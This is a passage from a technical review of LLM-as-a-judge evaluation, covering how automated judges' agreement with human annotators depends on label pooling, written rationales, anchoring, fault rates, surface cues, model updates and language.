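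Even with a broad panel, researchers have to decide whether to pool the labels. Pooling gives developers the single verdict per output they need to calculate a judge's error rates, and a majority vote removes individual annotators' slips. A detailed rubric can also leave little disagreement for pooling to discard, as in *Poli-Bias*, where the students reached a kappa of 0.81 on the random pairs.

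The opposing view is that treating the consensus as correct hides real variation in how people read a text. Kotte traces this view to papers by Plank and by Davani and colleagues (both 2022). Suppose seven annotators from one group and three from another label 30 outputs. The three members of the smaller group all reject 15 of the outputs, and everyone else accepts them. Three people also reject each of the other 15, but a different three each time. The majority label is "acceptable" for all 30, so a judge that accepts everything agrees perfectly with it. The pooled labels don't show that the smaller group rejected the same 15 outputs unanimously.

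Pooling labels is easier to defend when annotators judge whether two answers differ, because a rubric can specify which differences count. When they judge whether wording is insulting or slanted, pooling is harder to defend because the people described may notice something that others miss, and some outputs may have more than one defensible label. In these cases, researchers can keep the individual labels and report the judge's agreement with each group, as Omar and colleagues suggest for panels with lasting differences. This costs more because enough people from every group have to label the same outputs, and someone still has to decide which groups to include.

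## Explanations written by judges

Many judges write a short explanation, or rationale, along with each verdict. A rationale can help the judge reach the verdict, justify a verdict it has already given, or help a person decide whether to accept the verdict. It may succeed at one of these and fail at another, since a rationale that had no influence on the verdict could still persuade a reviewer.

### Reasons given before and after the verdict

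A language model writes from left to right, and each new word depends only on the prompt and the words before it. Suppose a judge checks the chatbot's sentence about prostaglandins and replies, "0. The leaflet does not mention prostaglandins." The 0 came first, so the explanation can't have caused it. With $x$ for the prompt, $v$ for the verdict and $e$ for the explanation,

$$P(v, e \mid x) = P(v \mid x)\,P(e \mid x, v).$$

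The first factor doesn't contain $e$, so cutting off the explanation would leave the verdict unchanged. The explanation may still be accurate, because whatever led to the 0 may also have shaped the wording that followed, but nothing guarantees this. (An instruction to explain is part of the prompt, so it can affect the verdict even when the explanation comes last.)

If the judge writes a rationale $r$ first, the order reverses:

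$$P(r, v \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, r).$$

A rationale written before the verdict can change it, but a judge may also favour one answer from the start and write reasons that fit. Many newer models reason at length before replying, then give the user a verdict with a short explanation. That explanation may omit the reasoning that decided the verdict.

### Does reasoning first raise agreement?

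*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with their "thinking" mode on and off. In this mode, a model writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict. The judges chose between two answers and saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, picked the answer that RewardBench marks as better.

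| Part of RewardBench | No reasoning | Seven worked examples | Rubric | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 94.3% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 69.4% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1% | 79.2% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times as much computation. Including seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took about eight times as much computation, because the examples made every prompt longer.

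Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found nearly the opposite for judges that give scores. Their four judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the scale ran from 1 to 9. Most programs keep only the score that the model considers most probable. Wang and colleagues also calculated an average from the probability $p_k$ that the model assigned to each score:

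$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,p_k$$

With averaged scores, judges were more accurate in 30 of 40 settings when they answered immediately than when they first wrote a brief explanation. Each setting combined one of the four judges, one of two ways of scoring, and one of five groups of items from RewardBench and MT-Bench.

Reasoning before scoring may concentrate an automated judge's probabilities on fewer scores. Suppose a judge that scores immediately gives Answer A a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and gives Answer B a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. The most probable score is 7 for both, but A has the higher average, 7.45 against 7.10. If the judge first writes that each answer is "good, with small gaps", it may then give both a 7 with near certainty, making their averages almost equal.

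Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing by having GPT-4o score single answers on RewardBench from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of its score averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Across the four judges, removing the reasoning raised accuracy on this task by 6.5 points when the score was the mean of the judge's distribution, but by only 1.4 points when it was the most probable score. This fits their explanation, since only the mean uses the spread.

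A judge could write many different rationales for the same answer, and each might lead to a different score. Its full range of opinion is

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, r),$$

but a single run uses only one rationale. Averaging several runs with different rationales could restore some of the spread, at several times the cost.

But narrowing can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning also narrowed the spread when the judges picked the better of two answers, and there it usually made the small models more accurate. Without reasoning, the accuracy of Prometheus 2, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, which is worse than chance. Reasoning helps if it adds more information than the narrowing removes.

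The two studies are compatible. Jayarao and colleagues' judges all chose between two answers and used a reasoning mode learned in training, while Wang and colleagues asked models without such a mode for a brief explanation. Most of the harm Wang and colleagues found was in the small models. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's averaged scores for single answers were 87.4% accurate with reasoning and 88.0% without it. On MT-Bench, they were 83.6% accurate with reasoning and 83.2% without it. These results give little reason to turn off reasoning in a current large model.

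### Tasks and judges that gain

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes on JudgeBench, RewardBench and its successor, mostly with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most with maths and coding. It helped little with safety and knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also read individual cases and found that reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, but made little difference when the better answer was obvious. It did harm when it led the judge to consider something irrelevant. Since reasoning also takes more computation, they trained a program to select the comparisons that need it.

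For factual accuracy, this suggests that reasoning can help a judge check a calculation but can't supply a date the model doesn't know. On factual recall and short questions, the two modes usually agreed. Reasoning may not help much with relevance either. In the Brazilian legal study, asking for a rationale first hardly changed the judges' agreement with the auditors on individual documents.

A clear standard can be more useful than reasoning. In judging safety, Jayarao and colleagues' largest model was 95.3% accurate with a rubric and 87.7% with reasoning, and their middle-sized model scored 84.5% with a rubric and 71.7% with reasoning. They say this is because safety judgments depend on a policy that the judge has to be told. Judgments of bias probably do too, since GPT-5 agreed with researchers much more closely about bias in news posts once its prompt defined the labels. The smallest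 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on safety with either method, so a judge also has to be capable enough to apply the standard.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, reached a similar conclusion about consistency. They compared judges' verdicts on the same pair of answers in both orders, without human labels. More reasoning made the verdicts only slightly more consistent. Having the judge first write its own rubric for each question reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. They attribute this to a judge's standard shifting from one pair to the next when it has no fixed criteria. The result doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate, because a judge can apply a bad rubric consistently.

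### Changing a label to test the explanation

If a rationale gives the real reasons for a verdict, changing something irrelevant should alter neither the rationale nor the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this by having five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compare 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so they were similar in quality. Of 100 pairs checked by two people, one person called 94 ties and the other 92.

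The summaries appeared under several conditions:

- no labels;
- one summary labelled as a language model's work and the other as the work of an older summarising program;
- the same labels swapped;
- a meaningless badge;
- swapped labels, which the researchers then corrected.

With a plain prompt and no labels, the judges split their choices almost evenly and never declared a tie, although the prompt allowed ties. With labels, they chose the first summary in 75% to 100% of pairs, and they did the same when the labels were swapped. If the judges had simply preferred the "language model" label, the swap should have reversed their choices. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but the judges don't seem to have responded to what the labels meant.

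The judges also changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases after learning that the labels had been wrong. No condition asked them again without new information, so some of these changes may be a reaction to being asked twice.

To see whether the explanations changed when the verdict didn't, Tapwal and colleagues converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and calculated

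$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_1, e_2)}{2},$$

where 0 means that two explanations point in the same direction and 1 that they point in opposite directions. They report an average of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. But a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines.

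A better sign of false reasons would be wording that shifts towards the label. On a scale from 0 to 1, a measure of this shift was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and at most 0.10 for the other three judges. Even for Mistral, fewer than half of the explanations were closer to the favoured label than to the other one. These scores would be more informative if compared with the same measure for explanations written without labels.

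A stricter procedure made the verdicts much more stable. The judge first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the text for each. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it couldn't edit. With or without labels, the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of pairs, close to the rates of the two human annotators. A prompt that only listed the four criteria produced ties in 71% to 84% of pairs without labels, but in only 7% to 22% with true or swapped labels. The published version of that prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may not have reasoned before giving a verdict.

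Nearly every pair was a tie, so the experiment can't show whether judges using locked notes would still detect a real difference in quality. The locked notes could have improved the judges' reasoning or made the judges less likely to choose a winner.

### Matching the passages that people marked

Researchers can also check whether a judge points to the same evidence as people. For INEX, a programme that evaluated search systems, human assessors highlighted all the relevant text in Wikipedia articles for each query. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) gave language models the same task, with six worked examples. Precision is the share of the model's highlighted text that people also highlighted, and recall is the share of people's highlighted text that the model also highlighted.

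GPT-4.1 mini's precision was 0.53 to 0.62, depending on the examples and the year of the data, so the assessors had not marked 38% to 47% of the text it highlighted. Its recall was 0.67 to 0.84. Llama 3.1 8B was less selective. With one set of examples, it highlighted more than half of the article in 81% of cases from 2009. Highlighting that much text raises recall whether or not a model is good at finding evidence.

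Articles with several separate relevant passages were harder. On the 2009 data, GPT-4.1 mini's precision was 0.62 when the relevant text formed one block and 0.50 when it didn't. Long articles with little relevant text were also harder. Little is known about how closely two assessors' highlights would match, so it's unclear how far these scores fall short of a person's.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the highlighted text had caused the judge's verdict. Saha and colleagues asked for verdicts and passages in separate prompts, and the results can conflict. When prompted for yes/no verdicts, GPT-4.1 mini rejected 39% of the 4,858 relevant documents from 2009, or about 1,900. When prompted for relevant passages from the same documents, it returned none for at most 340. It therefore identified relevant passages in at least 1,500 documents that it classified as irrelevant under the other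 prompt.

The second prompt implies that there is something to find. A developer who wants passages that explain a verdict should ask the judge to give them before the verdict, in the same reply. The passages could then influence the verdict, though this order wouldn't prove that they did.

### Showing the judge the answerer's reasoning

The model being graded may also write out its reasoning, which a developer could show to the judge as extra evidence. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested ten judges with and without this reasoning. The table covers five of them on 500 factual questions answered by Qwen3 8B, which got 23.2% right. The error rates and kappas are calculated from the published results. A separate model labelled the answers correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers, so the kappas measure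 agreement with that model's labels, not with human annotators.

| Judge (answer only → answer and reasoning) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 14% | 0.23 → 0.05 |
| GLM-4-Z1 32B | 75% → 85% | 81% → 43% | 0.49 → 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 70% → 71% | 0.44 → 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 55% → 77% | 0.31 → 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 71% → 92% | 0.48 → 0.52 |

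The two smaller judges became far more likely to accept wrong answers. In one case, Qwen3 8B gave the wrong name for the woman in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. Its reasoning, which convinced weaker judges, placed the song on the wrong album and then gave a plausible story about a fan who had taken part in the video.

Claude became stricter. Its percent agreement rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it rejected 44% of the correct answers. More than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its percent agreement just by rejecting more answers. Claude's kappa rose only slightly. DeepSeek-V3.1's improvement was larger but didn't carry over to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Its sensitivity there fell from 62% to 32%, and its percent agreement from 78.6% to 76.8%.

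Stronger judges were not immune to persuasion either. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, every judge accepted more of them after reading the reasoning.

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 39.2% when the statements came at the end, and 18.4% when they came at the start. The answers were the same each time, so their correctness can't explain the change. Replacing the true statements at the start with false ones raised acceptance slightly, to 23.4%, which suggests that the presence of the added statements affected GPT-4o's judgments more than whether they were true.

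Tu and colleagues' judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, and judges that do reason might be harder to mislead. A developer who adds the answerer's reasoning to a judge's prompt still has to remeasure the judge's error rates.

### Letting reviewers see the verdict

A judge's verdict and rationale may influence human annotators, which matters when researchers use the annotators' labels to check the judge. Annotators can label outputs without seeing the judge's verdict, or they can review the verdict and decide whether they agree with it. Reviewing is quicker but can inflate agreement through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An annotator may accept a plausible verdict without checking the evidence. When two labels are defensible, annotators are more likely to choose the one they were shown.

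Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used the review method in *LLMpedia*. They had language models write an encyclopedia from memory, and GPT-4.1 nano then judged whether reliable sources supported, refuted or didn't settle each claim. One annotator saw claims with the evidence and the judge's verdict, and either agreed or supplied another label. For claims the judge had checked against Wikipedia, the annotator reviewed 33 verdicts of each type.

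The paper reports agreement of 87.9% to 93.9% for the "supported" and "insufficient" verdicts but leaves out the "refuted" ones. The judge labelled 33 claims "refuted" and the annotator only 24, so the annotator must have overturned at least nine of the judge's "refuted" verdicts. Agreement on those verdicts was therefore at most 73%, and overall agreement on the Wikipedia claims was at most about 85%. The judge seldom used the "refuted" label in the full evaluation, so its errors with that label have little effect on the encyclopedia's overall score. But there was only one annotator, who always saw the judge's verdict, so there is no way to tell how much lower agreement would have been without it.

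*CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models answer questions about financial, medical and police records. Its check of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was closer to blind labelling. Two researchers decided whether to accept each of 750 answers, given the question and the reference answer. Kappa between their decisions and the judge's was 0.91.

The kappa could be this high without anchoring, because matching an answer to a reference is fairly easy. The judge's instructions were also very lenient. If the correct answer was a list of two record numbers, the judge was told to accept a list with one of them and two wrong numbers. The high kappa suggests that the researchers applied a similar standard, so the accepted answers weren't necessarily fully correct.

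Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had reviewers check the benchmark's questions, showing them each question with its proposed answer and the database query that produced it. Kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.93 to 0.96. Agreement between reviewers can't reveal anchoring if they all saw the same proposed answer, because that answer could have misled them all in the same way.

TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation compared the two methods directly. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Nandan Thakur and colleagues (2025) had assessors grade on a three-level scale how well cited documents supported the sentences in an answer. They made some assessments from scratch and others by editing a label from GPT-4o. The human label matched GPT-4o's in 56% of the assessments from scratch and in 72% of the edited ones. In the two human checks in *Poli-Bias*, agreement was also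 much higher when reviewers could see the judge's scores.

### Separating correction from anchoring

Seeing the judge's verdict can raise agreement by correcting annotators' mistakes. The verdict may reflect something the annotator missed, and a good explanation can direct a careless annotator to the right sentence. In the TREC study, an independent assessor labeled cases where the first assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed, and those labels correlated better with GPT-4o's than with the first assessor's. The specialists who checked research reports for *DeepFact* also became much more accurate when models presented evidence against their labels.

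Agreement alone can't distinguish the two effects. In the following invented example, a judge labels 80 of 100 outputs correctly. An annotator who doesn't see the judge's verdicts is right 90% of the time. In the second column, seeing the verdicts leads the annotator to correct every mistake on the outputs that the judge got right. In the third, it leads the annotator to change eight correct labels to incorrect ones.

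| | From scratch | Verdict corrects | Verdict misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator right, of 80 that the judge got right | 72 | 80 | 72 |
| Annotator right, of 20 that the judge got wrong | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Annotator's accuracy | 90% | 98% | 82% |
| Agreement with the judge | 74% | 82% | 82% |

Agreement rises by eight points in both cases, but the annotator's accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need outputs with known answers, or labels from a separate panel that never sees the judge's verdicts. They can then randomly assign outputs to annotators who see no verdict, the verdict alone, or the verdict with its rationale. Correction would make annotators more accurate on outputs the judge got right, while anchoring would make them less accurate on outputs it got wrong. Comparing the two groups that see the verdict would show whether the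 rationale helps annotators catch the judge's mistakes or makes those mistakes more convincing.

An accurate judge makes few mistakes to study. A judge with 90% accuracy gives only 20 wrong verdicts on 200 outputs. Researchers could add more by having the judge argue for incorrect labels, but annotators who notice many bad verdicts may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

A cheaper option is to have annotators label each output, then show them the judge's verdict and let them revise their labels. The first labels can be used to measure agreement without inflation from the verdict, and the revised ones may make a better annotated set. This design probably underestimates anchoring, because people may be reluctant to change a label they have already chosen.

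## Why high agreement on one annotated set may not carry over

Even a carefully annotated set covers only a small part of what a judge will grade. Later outputs may contain fewer faults, come from a newer model or use another language, and the judge's provider may update it. Any of these can change how often the judge agrees with people.

### How much agreement varies

In one of the broadest comparisons, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 annotated sets with more than 70,000 items. They prompted the models with the human annotators' original instructions where these were available. The models are now old, so the spread between tasks matters more than any single score. The table shows some results for GPT-4o. The last column gives one annotator's kappa with the pooled label, which probably includes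 that annotator's own vote.

| What people judged | Annotated set | GPT-4o with people | One annotator with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows an instruction | LLMBar, natural | 0.84 | not available |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | QAGS | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable English | CoLA | 0.34 | not available |
| Replies in a conversation | Topical Chat | 0.05 | 0.58 |
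| Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | DICES-990 | −0.24 | 0.27 |

A developer who had checked GPT-4o only on QAGS would have concluded that it was about as good as a person. On the safety conversations, however, it agreed with people less often than expected by chance, so its kappa was negative. People also agreed little with each other on those conversations, which could explain a kappa near zero but not a negative one. Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random label when a model refused to answer, but that does not explain the negative kappa either, because random labels also pull kappa towards zero.

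The best model varied by task. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both had an average kappa of 0.28, but Mixtral 8x22B beat them on CoLA with 0.54.

Agreement also varies among newer judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of judges that graded medical outputs. Percent agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in the 13 studies that reported it, and kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten that reported it. Agreement was 89% for checking facts in hospital summaries against patients' records, but 73% for grading mental-health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective.

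Those figures come from different studies with different judges, so many things could explain the range. But agreement also varied for a single judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators for ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 for concepts that researchers had altered.

Agreement also varied in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, a 2026 study in which three medical professionals and an automated judge scored 100 answers about cancer cases that the researchers had changed in various ways. The judge's kappa with the professionals' majority score was 0.67 for one type of change and 0.07 for another, though both figures are imprecise because each type had only 15 to 49 answers. Where kappa was 0.07, the average scores were still close, at 0.30 for the judge and 0.33 for the professionals. The judge's errors happened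 to cancel out in that average, but they might not on another set of answers.

### A different fault rate

Agreement can change even when the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. It grades 1,000 outputs from an early chatbot with a fault rate of 50%, then 1,000 from an improved version with a fault rate of 5%.

| | Fault rate 50% | Fault rate 5% |
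|---|---|---|
| Good outputs that the judge accepts | 450 of 500 | 855 of 950 |
| Bad outputs that the judge rejects | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 89.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Rejections that are right | 400 of 450 (89%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| Acceptances that are right | 450 of 550 (82%) | 855 of 865 (99%) |

Percent agreement rises and kappa falls, although the judge is no better or worse at recognising either kind of output. The practical change is in the rejections. With $f$ for the fault rate, $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity, the share of rejections that are right is

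$$\frac{f q_0}{f q_0 + (1-f)(1-q_1)}.$$

When faults are rare, false alarms outnumber correct rejections, because even a small error rate on many good outputs produces more rejections than there are bad outputs to find. For the improved chatbot, seven in ten of the judge's rejections are false alarms.

In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark about gaps in research plans, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with people on 85% of one kind of decision and 93% of another. Kappa was still about 0.70 for both, because the second kind had more lopsided labels.

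In practice, a judge's error rates may change with the fault rate. When developers fix a chatbot's obvious mistakes, the remaining faults are often subtler, and the judge may catch fewer of them. The judge would then do worse on the improved chatbot than the table indicates.

A developer can detect a change in the fault rate by labelling a random sample of recent outputs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that does this daily at Pinterest. It samples from logs of what users saw, weights the sample to represent the whole platform, and has a language model label it. The company continually checks those labels against a human-labelled set. The daily samples would quickly reveal a change in the fault rate, provided that the model's labelling errors had not changed too.

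A random sample contains few faults when faults are rare, so the developer also needs to label some of the judge's rejections. In the example with a 5% fault rate, labeling 100 rejections would let the developer estimate the share that are correct to within about nine percentage points. Missed faults are harder to find because only ten of the 865 accepted outputs are bad, so a sample of 100 would contain about one.

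### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem on a large scale. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, discriminatory framing or an incomplete answer. Analysts read the flagged outputs and decide whether to change the product. Over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model could not confirm 94% of those failures.

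To measure the problem, the team ran the judges on 2,482 synthetic cases and reviewed the flags. Only 24 of 4,002 flags (0.6%) were right. Most were wrong because real failures were so rare; the judges' error rate on good outputs was fairly ordinary. The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts in total, and the 3,978 false flags were fewer than 8% of them. That implies an average specificity of about 92%, slightly better than in the worked example.

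The team made three changes:

- **Repeated runs.** A case now reaches the main queue only if every run of the judge rejects it. Some judges still run once, while others run up to five times.
- **Different models.** The team chose a model for each judge, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many judges now fail an output only if the violation is unambiguous or affects most of the response. Others assess the response as a whole, where previously any item on a checklist could trigger a failure.

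After the changes, the judges produced 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 (48.9%) were right. The judge for shallow answers went from flagging 55% of the cases to flagging 0.12%.

Fewer flags could also mean more missed failures. To check for this, the team wrote 570 severe failures, 12 to 79 for each judge. The revised judges caught all of them, whereas the original judges caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the failure. This shows that the revised judges still detect severe failures, but Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how many moderate ones they miss.

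Requiring unanimity makes such misses more likely. If each run independently catches a moderate fault 80% of the time, all three runs will catch it only 51% of the time. Runs of the same judge usually agree more often than independent runs would, so unanimity misses fewer faults than this, but repetition also removes fewer false alarms. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the trade-off suitable for a queue of possible product changes, but not for moderating live conversations. Labelling a sample of the cases on which the runs disagreed would show what the main queue is missing.

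The improvement from 0.6% to 48.9% is also inexact, because reviewers checked the original flags partly with fixed rules and the later flags entirely by hand. The cases were synthetic, so neither percentage measures the share of correct flags in teachers' and students' real conversations.

### Annotators with a different standard

A judge can also seem to get worse because different people label the new set. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two reviewers and a judge graded 100 answers to questions about patients' health records. One reviewer accepted an answer if its main point matched the reference, while the other required complete agreement on the substance. The judge's kappa was 0.572 with the lenient reviewer and 0.957 with the strict one.

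The lenient reviewer accepted 26 answers, the strict reviewer 13 and the judge 14. These figures imply that the judge disagreed with the strict reviewer on one answer and with the lenient reviewer on 14. The researchers had chosen the strict standard in advance, so they could reasonably treat 0.957 as the main result. But a hospital that wanted the lenient standard would need to change the judge's prompt and check the judge again.

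The method of pooling labels can matter just as much. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%. On about a third of the items, the judge matched only a minority view or the experts had no majority view. If one study reported the 83% and another the 51%, the same judge would seem to agree with experts much more often in the first study.

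The type of annotator may matter too. On JUDGE-BENCH's graded scores, every model correlated better on average with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, but call this speculative. The two averages come from different annotated sets, so the experts may simply have labelled harder material.

To find out whether the human standard has changed, the new annotators can relabel part of the old set without seeing its labels. If they often disagree with the original annotators, lower agreement on the new set may have little to do with the judge.

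### Surface cues

An automated judge may agree with people on one set because the good and bad outputs there differ in superficial ways; for example, the good answers may be longer or use lists more often. If the next set lacks those cues, the judge has to rely on meaning, and its agreement may fall.

Chen and colleagues, whose edited scientific claims came up in the first section, used them to test whether judges rely on meaning. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged, which they call invariance. It should also change its verdict when the correct one changes. They call this second quality sensitivity, but "responsiveness" avoids confusion with the sensitivity used so far. With $J$ for the judge's verdict, $x$ for the claim and $x'$ for its edited version,

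$$\text{invariance} = \Pr\big(J(x') = J(x) \mid \text{correct verdict unchanged}\big),$$

$$\text{responsiveness} = \Pr\big(J(x') \neq J(x) \mid \text{correct verdict changed}\big).$$

Invariance and responsiveness don't guarantee each other. A judge that always accepts is perfectly invariant, but it never responds to edits that should change its verdict. One that reverses its verdict after any edit catches all of those changes but also reverses when the edit shouldn't matter.

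Suppose a small trial supports the claim "The tablet may reduce pain in adults." Changing "adults" to "all patients" widens the claim's scope. Deleting "may" makes the claim more certain without widening its scope. Both edited claims go beyond the evidence, so a judge that accepted the original should reject them. Changing only the formatting or word order should not affect the judge's verdict.

Three annotators independently checked whether each edit in 478 edited pairs had changed how much was claimed. Seven judges then scored the claims, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or higher. At those cut-offs, the judges averaged 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for responsiveness, as reported earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest responsiveness, at 0.561, while Llama 4 Scout reached only 0.093.

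The judges detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that strengthened one, with average responsiveness of 0.383 and 0.262 respectively. They were least responsive to the removal of a hedge such as "may", at 0.210. This is a concern for factual accuracy because the disputes over YouTube claims in an earlier section were often about the same kind of exaggeration.

The low figures partly reflect the test's design. If a judge gives the edited claim a worse score that doesn't cross the cut-off, the test counts this as no response. Most of the seven judges were also small or inexpensive models, so a stronger judge might do better. The invariance figure of 0.945, however, may be too high. Chen and colleagues had to drop two kinds of edit that made claims longer, because annotators couldn't agree on whether the meaning had changed. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether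 extra length sways a judge.

Public annotated sets often fail to expose this weakness. Chen and colleagues' predictors, which use only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, did well on MT-Bench's human votes and also beat the 50% expected from guessing on three other sets.

| Annotated set | Labels that surface form predicts |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
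| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

On the four paired sets, surface form alone reproduces roughly 55% to 67% of the labels. The study also covered a fifth set, HelpSteer2, but its answers are rated individually, so it has no comparable figure.

The useful cues also differ between sets. RewardBench was designed to keep judges from gaining by preferring long answers, so the shorter answer is better in 59.7% of its pairs. A judge that favours short answers has an advantage there, but would lose it on a set where people prefer detail. When Chen and colleagues trained a surface predictor on one set and tested it on another, kappa was only 0.157 in one of the two combinations with comparable labels and 0.109 in the other.

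Automated judges can agree less with human annotators when surface cues are misleading. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, one of the sets in JUDGE-BENCH, the worse answer often looks more polished but doesn't follow the instruction. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 on the natural part to 0.58 on the adversarial part, and Mixtral 8x7B's fell from 0.54 to 0.06.

Developers can check for this problem in two ways. One is to train a surface-only predictor on their annotated set and report its agreement beside the judge's, as Chen and colleagues recommend. It also helps to calculate the judge's agreement on just the items that the predictor gets wrong. The other way is to edit some outputs by hand, changing the facts in one copy and only the style in another. RM-Bench builds a similar check into the set by including answers in three styles, which probably explains why its labels were the hardest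 to predict from surface form.

### New answers and new questions

Developers replace chatbots more often than they relabel annotated sets. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects fine-tuned judges, which are models given extra training in grading. They trained each of three models, ranging from 8 to 24 billion parameters, with three methods, producing nine judges. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, in both orders, and had to pick the correct one each time.

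The answers came from two groups of models. The older or weaker group solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition maths problems, and the newer or stronger group solved 42% to 50%. All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers were less accurate on the stronger group's.

The judges seem to have learned features of the answers they trained on. Judges trained on the stronger group's answers showed the reverse pattern, and eight of the nine were less accurate on the weaker group's answers. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot whatever the judge's training, but that alone can't explain both results.

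Training judges on the stronger group's answers raised their accuracy on that group in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The new judges were also about as accurate as the original judges on the weaker group's answers, so replacing an old judge needn't make older systems much harder to grade.

Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to questions from the judges' training and on answers to questions the judges had never seen. Nearly every judge did worse on the unseen questions, and the largest model had the biggest drops.

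The study took all its labels from known correct answers, so it measured accuracy rather than agreement with annotators. It also didn't test judges that rely only on a prompt. Those judges have no training answers that could become outdated, but a developer may have written their rubrics and examples with an older chatbot's mistakes in mind.

To check whether the judge still agrees with human annotators on a new chatbot's answers, the developer should label some of them before relying on the judge's scores. To check agreement on new questions, the developer should split the annotated set by question, so that all answers to the same question fall in either the development part or the test part. Otherwise, the judge's agreement may look better than it would on questions from new users.

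### Other languages

Many researchers check a judge in English and then use it in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers on language technology that used judges in multilingual work or for languages with little training data. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or known correct labels in at least one language. In two, they checked only whether the judge was consistent, and in eight they did not check it at all.

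Even the 23 papers are less reassuring than they might seem. In one, researchers built a judge of conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another team translated MT-Bench into Arabic and relied on the original English results as evidence that the judge worked. Three of the eight papers without a check covered languages with little data, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

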